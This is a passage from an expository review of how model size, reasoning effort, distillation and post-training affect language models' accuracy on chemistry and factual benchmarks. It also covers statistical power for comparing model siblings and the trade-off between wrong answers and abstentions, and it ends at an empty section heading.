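Scores fell by an average of 13 points between the third tier and the hardest, although both follow the same syllabus. Baranwal and Vyas conclude that the hardest questions are difficult because they take more steps and combine more conditions, not because the models don't know the concepts. This would help explain why extra parameters bring only modest gains on those questions. However, even with a shared syllabus, the two tiers may also differ in how obscure their facts are.

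### Calculation problems

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *QCBench*, collected 350 chemistry problems that take explicit calculation with formulas, such as finding a free energy or an equilibrium concentration. They drew 250 from existing benchmarks, and a doctoral student in chemistry prepared others from standard university textbooks. The test includes several models that differ greatly in size:

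| Model | Parameters | Average over seven subfields | Share of all 350 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 20.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 38.3% | 39.7% |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 31.8% | 33.7% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 41.2% | 45.1% |

The larger Llama model did slightly worse than the smaller one, Llama 3.3. But Llama 3.3 is a later release, and Meta may have improved its post-training enough to make up for its size. OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models are a better comparison because OpenAI released them together and both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger has six times the parameters but scored less than two points higher. In the Qwen3 pair, the larger model has seven times the total parameters and scored four to six points higher, though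 it is a mixture-of-experts model and the smaller one is dense.

QwQ, a reasoning model from the developer of Qwen3, did far better than either Qwen3 model, answering 45.1% of the problems correctly against 27.4% for the Qwen3 model of the same size. It took about 262 seconds per problem, compared with 24. Differences between the servers may account for some of the extra time, but QwQ probably did much more computation per answer. For these calculations, training a model to reason and letting it do so raised accuracy much more than adding parameters did.

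Some of these scores depend on the marking method. Xie and colleagues used both a tolerance rule and xVerify, a small language model that checks whether two answers are equivalent. In one case they describe, Gemma 3 gave 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴ when the true value was 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷. The answer is about a thousand times too large, but a program that checks only the absolute difference would accept it because both numbers are so small. Under xVerify, the two gpt-oss models had almost identical average scores of 41.8% and 41.9%.

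### How many questions it takes to see a small difference

A score on 350 problems is an estimate of how the model would do on all problems of the same kind. If the model would answer a share p of them correctly, the standard error of its score on n problems is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. On 350 problems, it is 2.4 percentage points for a score of 28% and 2.6 for a score of 40%.

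Both siblings' scores have this error, so the difference between them is less certain than either score. The Qwen3 siblings differ by 6.3 points in the share of all problems answered correctly, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Researchers usually require a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and this one is slightly smaller. The gpt-oss difference of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. QwQ's lead of 17.7 points over the Qwen3 model of the same size is about five standard errors, which is too large to be explained by the choice of problems.

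The averages over subfields are noisier. The 12 problems on polymers together count as much as the 187 on physical chemistry, so a single polymer problem moves a model's average by more than a point. The standard error of such an average is about 3.5 points, but Xie and colleagues report much smaller margins, such as 0.4 points for QwQ. Those margins appear to show how much a model's score varied when it attempted the same problems again, and they leave out the uncertainty that comes from which problems were on the test.

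An evaluator can work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Suppose that one sibling's true score is 28% and the other's is 32%, and that the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (a "power" of 80%) at the usual 5% significance level. If each model gets its own random set of questions, the number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.28 × 0.72 + 0.32 × 0.68] / 0.04²

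or about 2,050. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and 0.04 is the difference to be detected. With only 350 questions per model, the same evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about ten points. A failure to find a significant difference on QCBench is therefore weak evidence that size makes no difference.

Pairing can greatly reduce this number. Both siblings normally answer the same questions, and some are hard for both. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores, so the evaluator can count only the questions that just one sibling gets right.

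Suppose that both siblings get 24% of the questions right, the larger alone gets another 8%, the smaller alone gets 4%, and both fail on 64%. Their scores are again 32% and 28%. Writing b for the 8% and c for the 4%, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

which comes to about 580, just over a quarter of the earlier figure. If the siblings disagreed on 20% of the questions instead of 12%, the number would rise to about 970. The saving depends on how often the siblings succeed and fail on the same questions.

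Models in the same family probably often get the same questions right and wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores of four leading models from different developers rose and fell together across chemistry tasks, with every pairwise correlation above 0.8. Siblings share more of their training than those models do, so their results are likely to overlap even more. A paired comparison requires each model's result on each question, but most published tables contain only total scores.

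### Reading and writing molecular structures

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O, in which the letters are atoms, the equals sign is a double bond, the parentheses enclose a branch, and the hydrogen atoms are implied. Because a molecule's structure determines many facts about it exactly, software can generate questions and mark the answers without anyone writing an answer key.

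In *MOLECULARIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) used this to build three kinds of questions, 5,111 in all, about 849 molecules. In counting questions, the model gives the number of times a feature occurs, such as the two oxygen atoms in acetic acid. In indexing questions, it gives the feature's positions, which for those oxygens are atoms 2 and 3, numbering from zero. In generation questions, it writes a molecule that meets a description, such as one with a secondary amine. Many molecules might qualify, and the chemistry program RDKit can check any of them.

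Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open models, giving each model three attempts at each question. The table shows the percentage correct for a smaller and a larger model in each of several families. "Effort" is a setting on gpt-oss models that controls how much they reason before answering.

| Siblings | Overall | Counting | Indexing | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 to 27 billion | 5.8 to 7.9 | 6.4 to 9.9 | 2.8 to 1.4 | 8.4 to 12.7 |
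| Qwen3 dense, 8 to 32 billion | 11.3 to 15.6 | 12.5 to 17.0 | 5.9 to 9.1 | 15.8 to 21.0 |
| Qwen3 mixtures, 30 to 235 billion | 22.7 to 39.2 | 23.0 to 37.1 | 16.5 to 34.5 | 29.4 to 46.7 |
| gpt-oss, 20 to 120 billion, low effort | 10.8 to 15.9 | 13.0 to 17.1 | 5.7 to 10.7 | 14.0 to 20.3 |
| gpt-oss, medium effort | 27.2 to 26.5 | 27.9 to 29.1 | 22.2 to 22.3 | 32.1 to 28.0 |
| gpt-oss, high effort | 35.8 to 47.5 | 39.1 to 46.8 | 32.8 to 42.5 | 35.2 to 53.7 |

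The overall scores have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6 points, much smaller than on QCBench because there are many more questions. The overall gains are well beyond chance in every row except gpt-oss at medium effort, where the siblings are about equal. These gains are the clearest evidence from any of these benchmarks that larger siblings are more accurate at chemistry. Memorised exam questions are unlikely to explain them, because software chose the molecules and calculated the answers.

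In the gpt-oss rows, scores also depend heavily on reasoning effort. Raising it from low to high adds 25 points for the smaller model and nearly 32 for the larger, more than the difference between the sizes at any setting. The larger model leads by almost 12 points at high effort but ties with the smaller one at medium, so an evaluator who tested only one setting could conclude either that size matters or that it doesn't. Bartmann and colleagues don't explain the tie, but the two models may reason for different lengths of time at medium effort.

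The Qwen3 results are harder to interpret. The 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, scored 22.7%, well above the 32-billion-parameter dense model. Size can't explain this, because the mixture model has fewer parameters both in total and per token. Different post-training is a more likely cause, and it may also account for some of the large gain between the two mixture models.

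In the Gemma 3 family, counting improved with size but indexing got worse. The same happened in Gemma 2 between 9 and 27 billion parameters, where counting rose from 3.9% to 6.6% and indexing fell from 1.9% to 0.9%. A model can sometimes guess a count, since many molecules have one ring or two oxygen atoms, but exact positions are much harder to guess. Part of the larger Gemma models' gain in counting may therefore be better guessing. Among the ten best models overall, indexing scores were usually only slightly lower than counting scores, which suggests that these models mostly find the features they count.

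A modest advantage on single questions can become a large one when several answers all have to be right. Bartmann and colleagues sometimes asked for five features of a molecule at once and gave credit only if all five were correct. With high effort, the smaller and larger gpt-oss models scored 51.4% and 61.5% on single requests, and 10.4% and 21.2% on requests for five. The larger model was right about 1.2 times as often as the smaller on single requests and about twice as often on requests for five. If success on each item were independent, the ratio would grow from 1.2 to about 2.5 over five items. The actual increase is smaller because success on one item tends to go with success on the others. A similar effect would occur in any long procedure that a single error can ruin.

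The gap was also wider on more complex molecules. At high effort, the larger gpt-oss model led the smaller one by about 6 points on the simplest molecules (55.2% to 49.3%) and by 10 points on the most complex (34.9% to 24.9%).

### Valid notation and the correct molecule

A model can learn the grammar of SMILES, a text notation for molecules, without learning much chemistry. Its answer can therefore be valid SMILES and still be wrong, just as a grammatical sentence can be false. For example, a model asked for a molecule containing a ketone (a carbon chain with an oxygen double-bonded to a carbon inside it) might answer CCO, which is a valid string but describes ethanol, which has no ketone.

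Bartmann and colleagues counted the answers that had the right form, whether or not they were correct. The right form is a whole number for counting, a list of whole numbers for indexing and a valid SMILES string for generation. The top models often gave 80–90% of their answers in the right form, but even the best model answered only 47.5% of questions correctly. Most failures were therefore well-formed answers with the wrong content. Reporting only the share of valid strings would make these models look far better at chemistry than they are.

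Chemical names can mislead in the same way. In one failure that Baranwal and Vyas report, a model asked to choose the product of a reaction picked "3,3-dimethyl-2-butene". The name looks like those of the other options, but the molecule cannot exist because its third carbon would need five bonds and carbon forms four.

Another useful check is to write the same molecule in different ways. Acetic acid can be CC(=O)O or OC(C)=O, depending on which atom the writer starts from, and a model that worked from the structure would treat both alike. When Bartmann and colleagues rewrote molecules in less common but equivalent forms, the ten best models all did worse, so even these models depend partly on familiar patterns of characters.

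For all ten of those models, wrong answers were longer on average than correct ones, so length was not a sign of better chemistry either. This is probably because models write more when a problem is hard or their reasoning goes wrong. A reader who took length as a sign of care would therefore tend to trust the wrong answers.

Models trained specially on chemistry mostly did worse than general models of the same size. TxGemma, a version of Gemma 2 that Google DeepMind adapted for drug development, scored 2.6% with 9 billion parameters and 5.0% with 27 billion, while the ordinary Gemma 2 models scored 4.0% and 6.9%. On average, the share of answers in the right form was 18 percentage points lower for chemistry models than for the models they started from. Part of their deficit therefore comes from following instructions less well, which a program that marks final answers can't fully separate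 from weaker chemistry.

Ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters, shows how narrow such training can be. It scored 17.5% on generation (writing a molecule to meet a request), which resembled tasks in its training, and 0.1% on indexing (locating a feature in a molecule). A general-purpose Mistral model of the same size scored 14.1% on generation and 1.6% on indexing.

The same caution applies to models trained only on molecular strings. Developers often track such a model's progress by its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next character. A larger model can lower its loss by learning how to close rings and brackets or which fragments commonly occur together. But a string doesn't contain the molecule's solubility or toxicity, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee better predictions of these properties, and checking for improvement requires a test on measured properties.

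### Research tasks and the three sizes of GPT-5

Song and colleagues wanted questions closer to the work scientists do. Panels of experts chose 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and prepared 1,125 questions with checkable answers. The models tested included GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and full-size GPT-5, whose parameter counts OpenAI has not published.

All three models ran at high reasoning effort, and accuracy rose from nano to mini and from mini to the full model in all four fields. Song and colleagues show the scores only in a chart, without exact values. If size made no difference, the three models would rank in order of size about one time in six in any one field, and about one time in 1,300 in all four. Chance is a poor explanation for the pattern, though the models could also differ in training.

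Song and colleagues also argue that gains from size may be slowing, because GPT-5 barely improved on o3, an earlier OpenAI model. This comparison is weaker evidence because o3's size is secret, and they only estimate that it falls between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. It also reflects progress between generations more than differences between model sizes within a family.

Song, Lu and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for "Evaluating LLMs in Scientific Discovery"* describes the 276 chemistry questions, which cover twelve kinds of task. The number per task varies, from 58 on estimating molecular properties to only 5 on deducing a structure from an infrared spectrum. Full-size GPT-5 scored 0.85 out of 1 on retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ones that could be used to make it. It scored 0.23 on deducing a structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR)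 data, which reveal how atoms are connected.

Part of that difference may come from the question format. The retrosynthesis questions are multiple-choice, and many of the wrong options come from unrelated reactions, so a model can sometimes eliminate them. The NMR questions require a model to write the whole molecule, though it earns partial credit for a similar structure. The two scores therefore don't show how much better GPT-5 is at one skill than at the other.

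The small tasks also make the averages unstable. When GPT-5's reasoning effort rose from medium to high, its average chemistry score rose from 0.53 to 0.60. The published changes for each task show that the entire rise came from nine additional correct answers in five tasks with ten or fewer questions each. The larger tasks hardly changed, so the net gain over all 276 questions was also about nine, which is 3 points instead of 7 if every question counts equally. Giving every task equal weight can similarly exaggerate a difference between models in the same family.

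### Recall, calculation and structure compared

Chemistry benchmarks provide the weakest evidence on recall, mainly because few of them isolate it. The easy ChemPro questions are the closest to simple recall, and small models answer nearly all of them correctly. On the hardest tier, average multiple-choice scores rose from 62% in the 7-billion-parameter class to 77% in the 70-billion class for biochemistry, and from 42% to 54% for organic chemistry. Scores for physical chemistry, which involves more calculation, rose from 48% to 61% but peaked at 67% in the 32-billion class. These averages cover different mixtures of community models, so they can't show that size helps recall more than calculation. Better evidence on recall comes from the factual tests that Li and Smith and colleagues ran outside chemistry.

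Knowing chemistry and calculating with it seem to be separate abilities. Xie and colleagues compared their QCBench results with those from ChemBench, a broader test with many questions on facts and concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third on ChemBench with 62%, but nineteenth of 24 on QCBench with 27%. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 52% on ChemBench and about 20% on QCBench. The percentages aren't directly comparable because ChemBench includes multiple-choice questions, but Claude's fall in rank suggests that the two tests measure different things. A larger model in a family could therefore recall more constants and still fail at problems that require using them.

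For calculation, the evidence supports a small gain from size and a much larger one from reasoning. QCBench has too few problems to measure the small gain well or to rule out an advantage of several points for the larger gpt-oss model. For structure, the gain from size is clear in several families, and it increases when the models have to get several things right at once.

These results count against the fluency-only hypothesis, under which larger and smaller models would score about the same on questions with checkable answers. They also show that choosing a larger model is not always the best way to get more accurate chemistry answers. On Bartmann and colleagues' questions, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 35.8% at high effort, while the larger one, with six times as many parameters, scored 26.5% at medium effort.

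## Training experiments that change style without changing knowledge

Larger models in a family usually score higher on chemistry tests, but released models in the same family rarely differ only in size. Researchers who train their own models can choose what to vary. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the models' writing changed drastically, but their test scores did not improve.

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

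In 2023, several groups fine-tuned (trained further) small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting imitations nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues checked such claims by training their own imitations. They started from three base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They trained these mostly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, and varied the amount of text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

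About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new requests without knowing which came from ChatGPT. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Gudibande and colleagues had removed requests for code because crowd workers could not review them reliably.

On tests with checkable answers, however, adding more ChatGPT conversations left scores flat or lowered them. The study used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (programming problems).

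Imitation training changed the models' style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, while LLaMA tuned on 150 million tokens of imitation data did so 81% of the time. This nearly equaled the rate for ChatGPT itself, whose second answer was also a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before tuning and 99% after tuning on only 20 million tokens.

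A larger base model raised both the test scores and the ratings. Adding more imitation data did not keep raising either, and the ratings levelled off quickly.

This design separates the causes better than a comparison of released siblings, because the researchers could change style and size independently. Adding conversations to a fixed base changes mainly its manner, so flat test scores mean that the new manner brought no new knowledge with it. Giving the same conversations to a larger base keeps the lessons in style constant, so higher test scores must come from the base. The scores on Natural Questions show both comparisons:

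| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. The larger LLaMA leads by three to five points in every row, whatever the fine-tuning.

The fall from 17% to 10% may reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers rather than a loss of knowledge. The usual scoring for this test requires an exact match, so a conversational sentence that contains the right answer would fail. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between conversational training and the tests. The experiment also gives weaker evidence about size than about style, because GPT-2 is older than LLaMA and was trained on different text. Only the step from 7 to 13 billion parameters compares models from the same family.

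The last row of the table is the main exception to the headline result. To make that training set, Gudibande and colleagues showed ChatGPT examples of real test questions and had it write 6,000 similar ones with answers. After tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 13-billion one, and tuning the 13-billion model closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Some of this gain may come from new facts, and some may come only from learning to answer in a few words, which raises exact-match scores.

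### Does post-training only change manner?

Another 2023 project, LIMA, led to the broader superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. According to an expert-written summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), LIMA's developers tuned LLaMA on only 1,000 chosen examples, and people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. But this result measures preference, and the ChatGPT imitations had done well in preference ratings without gaining knowledge.

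*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) measured style separately from accuracy. When researchers tuned models on mathematics and multi-step questions, style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples. Accuracy kept rising with more examples, mainly because the models' reasoning improved. The tuned models could also learn and use facts from after their pretraining cutoff. The hypothesis therefore looks roughly right about style but wrong about reasoning.

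Style and accuracy are also related. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a small change made a model open its answer with "To find", which led it to restate the goal and work in steps. Models that answer this way are right more often.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis measurable by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, where the program can use a particular model. With a pretrained model, a program of a few kilobytes can be enough for strong results in mathematics, translation or following instructions. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, which can hold only about 170 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, so such a program can't supply much factual knowledge.

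Reaching higher scores often took a program of megabytes or gigabytes with a model that had only been pretrained, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. Post-training therefore seems to make it easy to use abilities that pretraining had already made accessible. The measurement doesn't rule out that post-training also adds some knowledge, since it can change every parameter in the model.

### Teaching small models to reason

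Imitation became much more effective once the teacher's text included its reasoning. A reasoning model writes a long trace before it answers, trying approaches, checking results and changing course. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1.

The smallest of these students has 1.5 billion parameters. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 28.9%, while OpenAI's much more capable general model GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Guessing would score about 25%. Competition mathematics requires few facts and a lot of method, and the small model had evidently learned the method.

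*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't give scores for the student models before tuning, but Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report scores from before and after tuning in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They had R1 solve 920 old AIME problems and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on the solutions, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.8% to 61.2%.

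Its score on GPQA Diamond, which tests biology, physics and chemistry, also rose from 34.9% to 60.0%, although the training problems were all mathematics. Those problems can't have taught the model more science, so it must have made better use of what it already stored, or at least become better at giving complete answers to multiple-choice questions. Its average answer on this test grew from 565 tokens to more than 10,000.

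Three other models with the same base support this reading. Their developers trained them without a teacher's solutions, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts when the final answer is correct. The models scored between 48.4% and 57.7% on GPQA Diamond, so most of the gain in science didn't depend on R1's text.

The students also copy R1's verbal habits. The model that Hu and colleagues trained often wrote "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which its base model rarely used. When they blocked these words, its scores fell somewhat but stayed comparable, so it had learned more than the words themselves. In *ReJump* (2025), distilled students also explored and re-checked more than their base models did, which helps in a number puzzle that rewards trial and error but can lower scores on ordinary mathematics problems.

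Three projects fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on reasoning traces. Their combined results allow a rough repeat of the 2023 comparison between base size and amount of data. The first column comes from *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), the second from *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) and the third from *DeepSeek-R1*. Scores are percentages on GPQA in the first column and on GPQA Diamond in the other two.

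| Parameters | About 1,000 traces | 105,000 traces | 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17.7 | – | 33.8 |
| 3 billion | 24.7 | 34.3 | – |
| 7 billion | 16.7 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| 14 billion | 41.4 | 51.5 | 59.1 |
| 32 billion | 60.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 |

Unlike in 2023, more data helped the smaller models a great deal. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 32 points higher in the last column than in the first. The 32-billion-parameter model scores only 2 points higher with 800 times as much data, which suggests that about 1,000 traces were enough to bring out what it could do. The larger model still scores higher in every column, but its lead over the 7-billion-parameter model shrinks from 43 points to 13.

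Some of the shrinkage has causes unrelated to science. Scores of 17% are below guessing, so the small models in the first column were probably failing to finish or to name an option. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small students that repeat themselves and re-check endlessly without giving an answer. The columns also come from different laboratories with different training sets. When the researchers behind the first column tested DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, they got 40.4% rather than 33.8%, so gaps of a few points between columns mean little.

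### What happens to facts

If training on reasoning traces also transferred the teacher model's knowledge, student models should improve on short factual questions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared DeepSeek's student models with the models they started from on SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. An AI judge marked the answers, so correct ones could still count if they took an unexpected form.

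| Starting model | SimpleQA, before and after | TriviaQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 5.1% to 5.2% | 64.3% to 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 9.7% to 7.4% | 64.1% to 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7.2% to 3.9% | 63.2% to 47.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 21.9% to 16.9% | 74.1% to 75.2% |

R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA. None of its four students moved meaningfully closer to that score, and three got worse. Few of the 800,000 samples can have covered SimpleQA's obscure facts, so this doesn't prove that traces can't teach facts. It does show that training a student on reasoning doesn't also transfer the teacher's general knowledge. After the same training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student answered more than four times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as the 8-billion one.

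A model can score lower on a test and still store the facts. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training mostly changes how well a model finds what it has stored. They asked models for the meanings of medical codes, which are organized in a hierarchy of chapters and sections. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, got 54% right when asked directly and 72% when told to work down through the hierarchy first. The instruction contained no medical facts, so the model must already have stored many of the answers it had failed to give.

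They also ran a controlled experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. From factual questions that the model had failed three times, they picked some whose answers are common in web text and so were probably stored in the model. They then trained the model on other, rare facts of different kinds. Reinforcement learning on the rare facts raised its score on the common ones from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same rare facts raised it only to about 1%. The training never included the common facts, so the gain must come from better retrieval. The gain is modest, since the model still failed about nine in ten of the questions about common facts.

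Distilled models did worse at this kind of search. On the medical codes, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 22%, DeepSeek's distilled version and the ordinary post-trained version both scored 38%, and a reasoning version scored 48%. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers and found that in 80% of them, the model wrote words such as "wait" as if correcting itself but kept its first guess. This is a new form of the 2023 problem, because the model copied the wording of self-correction without correcting its answers.

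Some student models also become more likely to give false answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models gave more untruthful answers and false judgements on three benchmarks after large-scale training on long traces or with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) suggests that students inherit overconfidence from teachers whose training rewarded guessing.

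### Distillation earlier in training

Developers of model families also distil during pretraining, or during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. The student then sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, as well as the token that actually comes next. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, tested this with a student of 1 billion parameters and teachers of up to 13 billion from the same family, OLMo-2. The student minimises

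loss = (1 − α) × (error on the real text) + α × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

where α sets how much the teacher counts.

When the student started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall compared with ordinary training on the same text. For a student already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation with α at 0.5 and a 7-billion-parameter teacher produced a higher average reasoning score than ordinary training (36% against 26%) but lower average factual recall (29.0% against 30.3%).

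The formula shows why. Suppose that the student gives the correct next token a probability s and the teacher gives it t. In the standard version of the method, the training step pushes the student towards that token with a strength proportional to

(1 − s) − α(1 − t)

If s is 0.05 and α is 0.5, a confident teacher with t = 0.95 gives a push of 0.925, close to the 0.95 of ordinary training, while an unsure teacher with t = 0.10 gives a push of only 0.50. Teachers tend to be confident about the next step in a calculation and unsure about an obscure name or date. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident and only 5% of those on which it was least confident, so most of the facts it had yet to learn were ones for which the teacher gave a weaker push.

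The loss of recall was small, and He and colleagues largely avoided it by using the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where it was most certain. After post-training, the difference in recall disappeared. Distillation can therefore pass on facts, but in these experiments it did so during pretraining on 100 billion tokens, hundreds of times more text than in the largest imitation dataset of 2023.

### What a small chemistry model could learn from a large one

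None of these experiments tested chemistry alone, and GPQA mixes it with two other sciences, so applying their results to chemistry takes some inference. A few hundred good examples would probably teach a small model to write like a chemist. Worked solutions could teach it to set up an equilibrium and check whether a shortcut is valid, if it is large enough to finish long reasoning. A few thousand questions on one narrow topic, such as the ionisation constants of common acids, could raise its accuracy on that topic. ether0's chemistry scores were uneven, which showed that training on one kind of task may not help with others.

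Recalling a wide range of rarely mentioned properties seems to require a larger base model or much more pretraining on text that contains them. A small model distilled from a larger one, as in Qwen3, may therefore write much like the larger model and come fairly close to it in mathematics, but recall much less. Neither its writing nor its mathematics score is a good guide to whether it will give the right boiling point.

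## Wrong answers and abstentions as models grow

A small model that never stored a compound's boiling point can abstain or give a plausible but wrong number. A test that reports only accuracy scores both responses the same, even though an abstention would prompt the user to check a handbook and a wrong number could mislead them.

A larger model in a family can therefore give both more right answers and more wrong answers than a smaller one. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 50. The larger model gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its accuracy is 20 percentage points higher, but it gives twice as many wrong answers, and 56% of the answers it gives are correct, compared with 60% for the small model.

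### TruthfulQA and an early inverse trend

TruthfulQA (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, reported the best-known early case of larger models doing worse. Its 817 questions were written to invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one open model family, the 6-billion-parameter model answered truthfully 17 percentage points less often than the 125-million-parameter one.

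Lin and colleagues thought the larger models were less truthful because they had learned more of what people write, which often includes popular misconceptions. Part of the small models' lead also came from saying less, because the scoring counted answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful and the larger models gave more informative answers.

Later models did not follow this trend. When Meta ran the test on its Llama 2 models in 2023, before any post-training, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from about a third at 7 billion parameters to about half at 70 billion. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-4 before post-training did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and that post-training greatly improved its score. Some of the later gains may come from models having seen the test in their training data, since its questions and answers have been on the web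 since 2021.

TruthfulQA matters less for specialised chemistry than for everyday beliefs. Few people hold a mistaken belief about the ionisation constant of acetic acid, for example, so a larger model has no popular error to learn.

### Three model families and three outcomes

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a similar problem on questions that don't depend on misconceptions. They tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. The models of known size ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. Some had only been pretrained, and others had also been post-trained. Six sizes of BLOOM and three of LLaMA came in both versions, which helps separate the effects of size and post-training.

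The questions covered five domains:

| Domain | Questions | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another |
| Science | 1,544 | Choose the right option, from basic facts to graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry |
| Transformations | 730 | Rework given information, such as a schedule or a list of drugs |

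Zhou and colleagues rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how many people would be expected to fail it. A question on what happens when light shines through a diamond scored 37, and one on the missing reagents in an organic synthesis scored 99.97. They asked the models every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million responses, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

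Accuracy rose with size and with post-training, but larger models did not give fewer wrong answers, and among models without post-training, the larger ones gave considerably more. Each question is answered correctly, answered wrongly or avoided, so if accuracy rises and errors don't fall, avoidance must fall by at least as much as accuracy rises. Post-training had a stronger effect than size. Post-trained models avoided far fewer questions than the others and gave many more wrong answers, and GPT-4 avoided almost none.

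In this study, avoidance includes any output that can't be read as an answer, and models without post-training mostly failed by producing such text. Post-trained models gave explicit "I don't know" answers more often, which is an improvement, but not often enough to offset the overall fall in avoidance. Much of the avoidance that disappeared was therefore useless text rather than recognition of ignorance. Accuracy rose, but the remaining errors also became more fluent, and readers can't spot a plausible error as easily as useless text.

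The models also did not abstain much more on harder questions, where they were more likely to be wrong. They still made mistakes on easy questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 was an exception on science questions, with nearly perfect results up to medium difficulty.

### Whether people noticed the errors

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people could catch these mistakes. They recruited participants, mostly non-experts, through the survey platform Prolific. Participants read questions with a model's outputs and marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or chose "unsure". The most serious error a participant could make was to mark a wrong answer as correct.

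Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which participants accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe. Anyone can check these by redoing a short sum or comparing the letters of two words. On the science questions, the mistake was too common at every level of difficulty. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to them, even though they could choose "unsure".

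These participants were rating answers in a survey. People who have to act on an answer have more reason to check it, and may discover an error when the work fails, so trials of non-experts at work are better evidence about uplift. The survey does show that non-experts can't be relied on to catch a model's scientific errors just by reading its answers.

### Objections to the 2024 study

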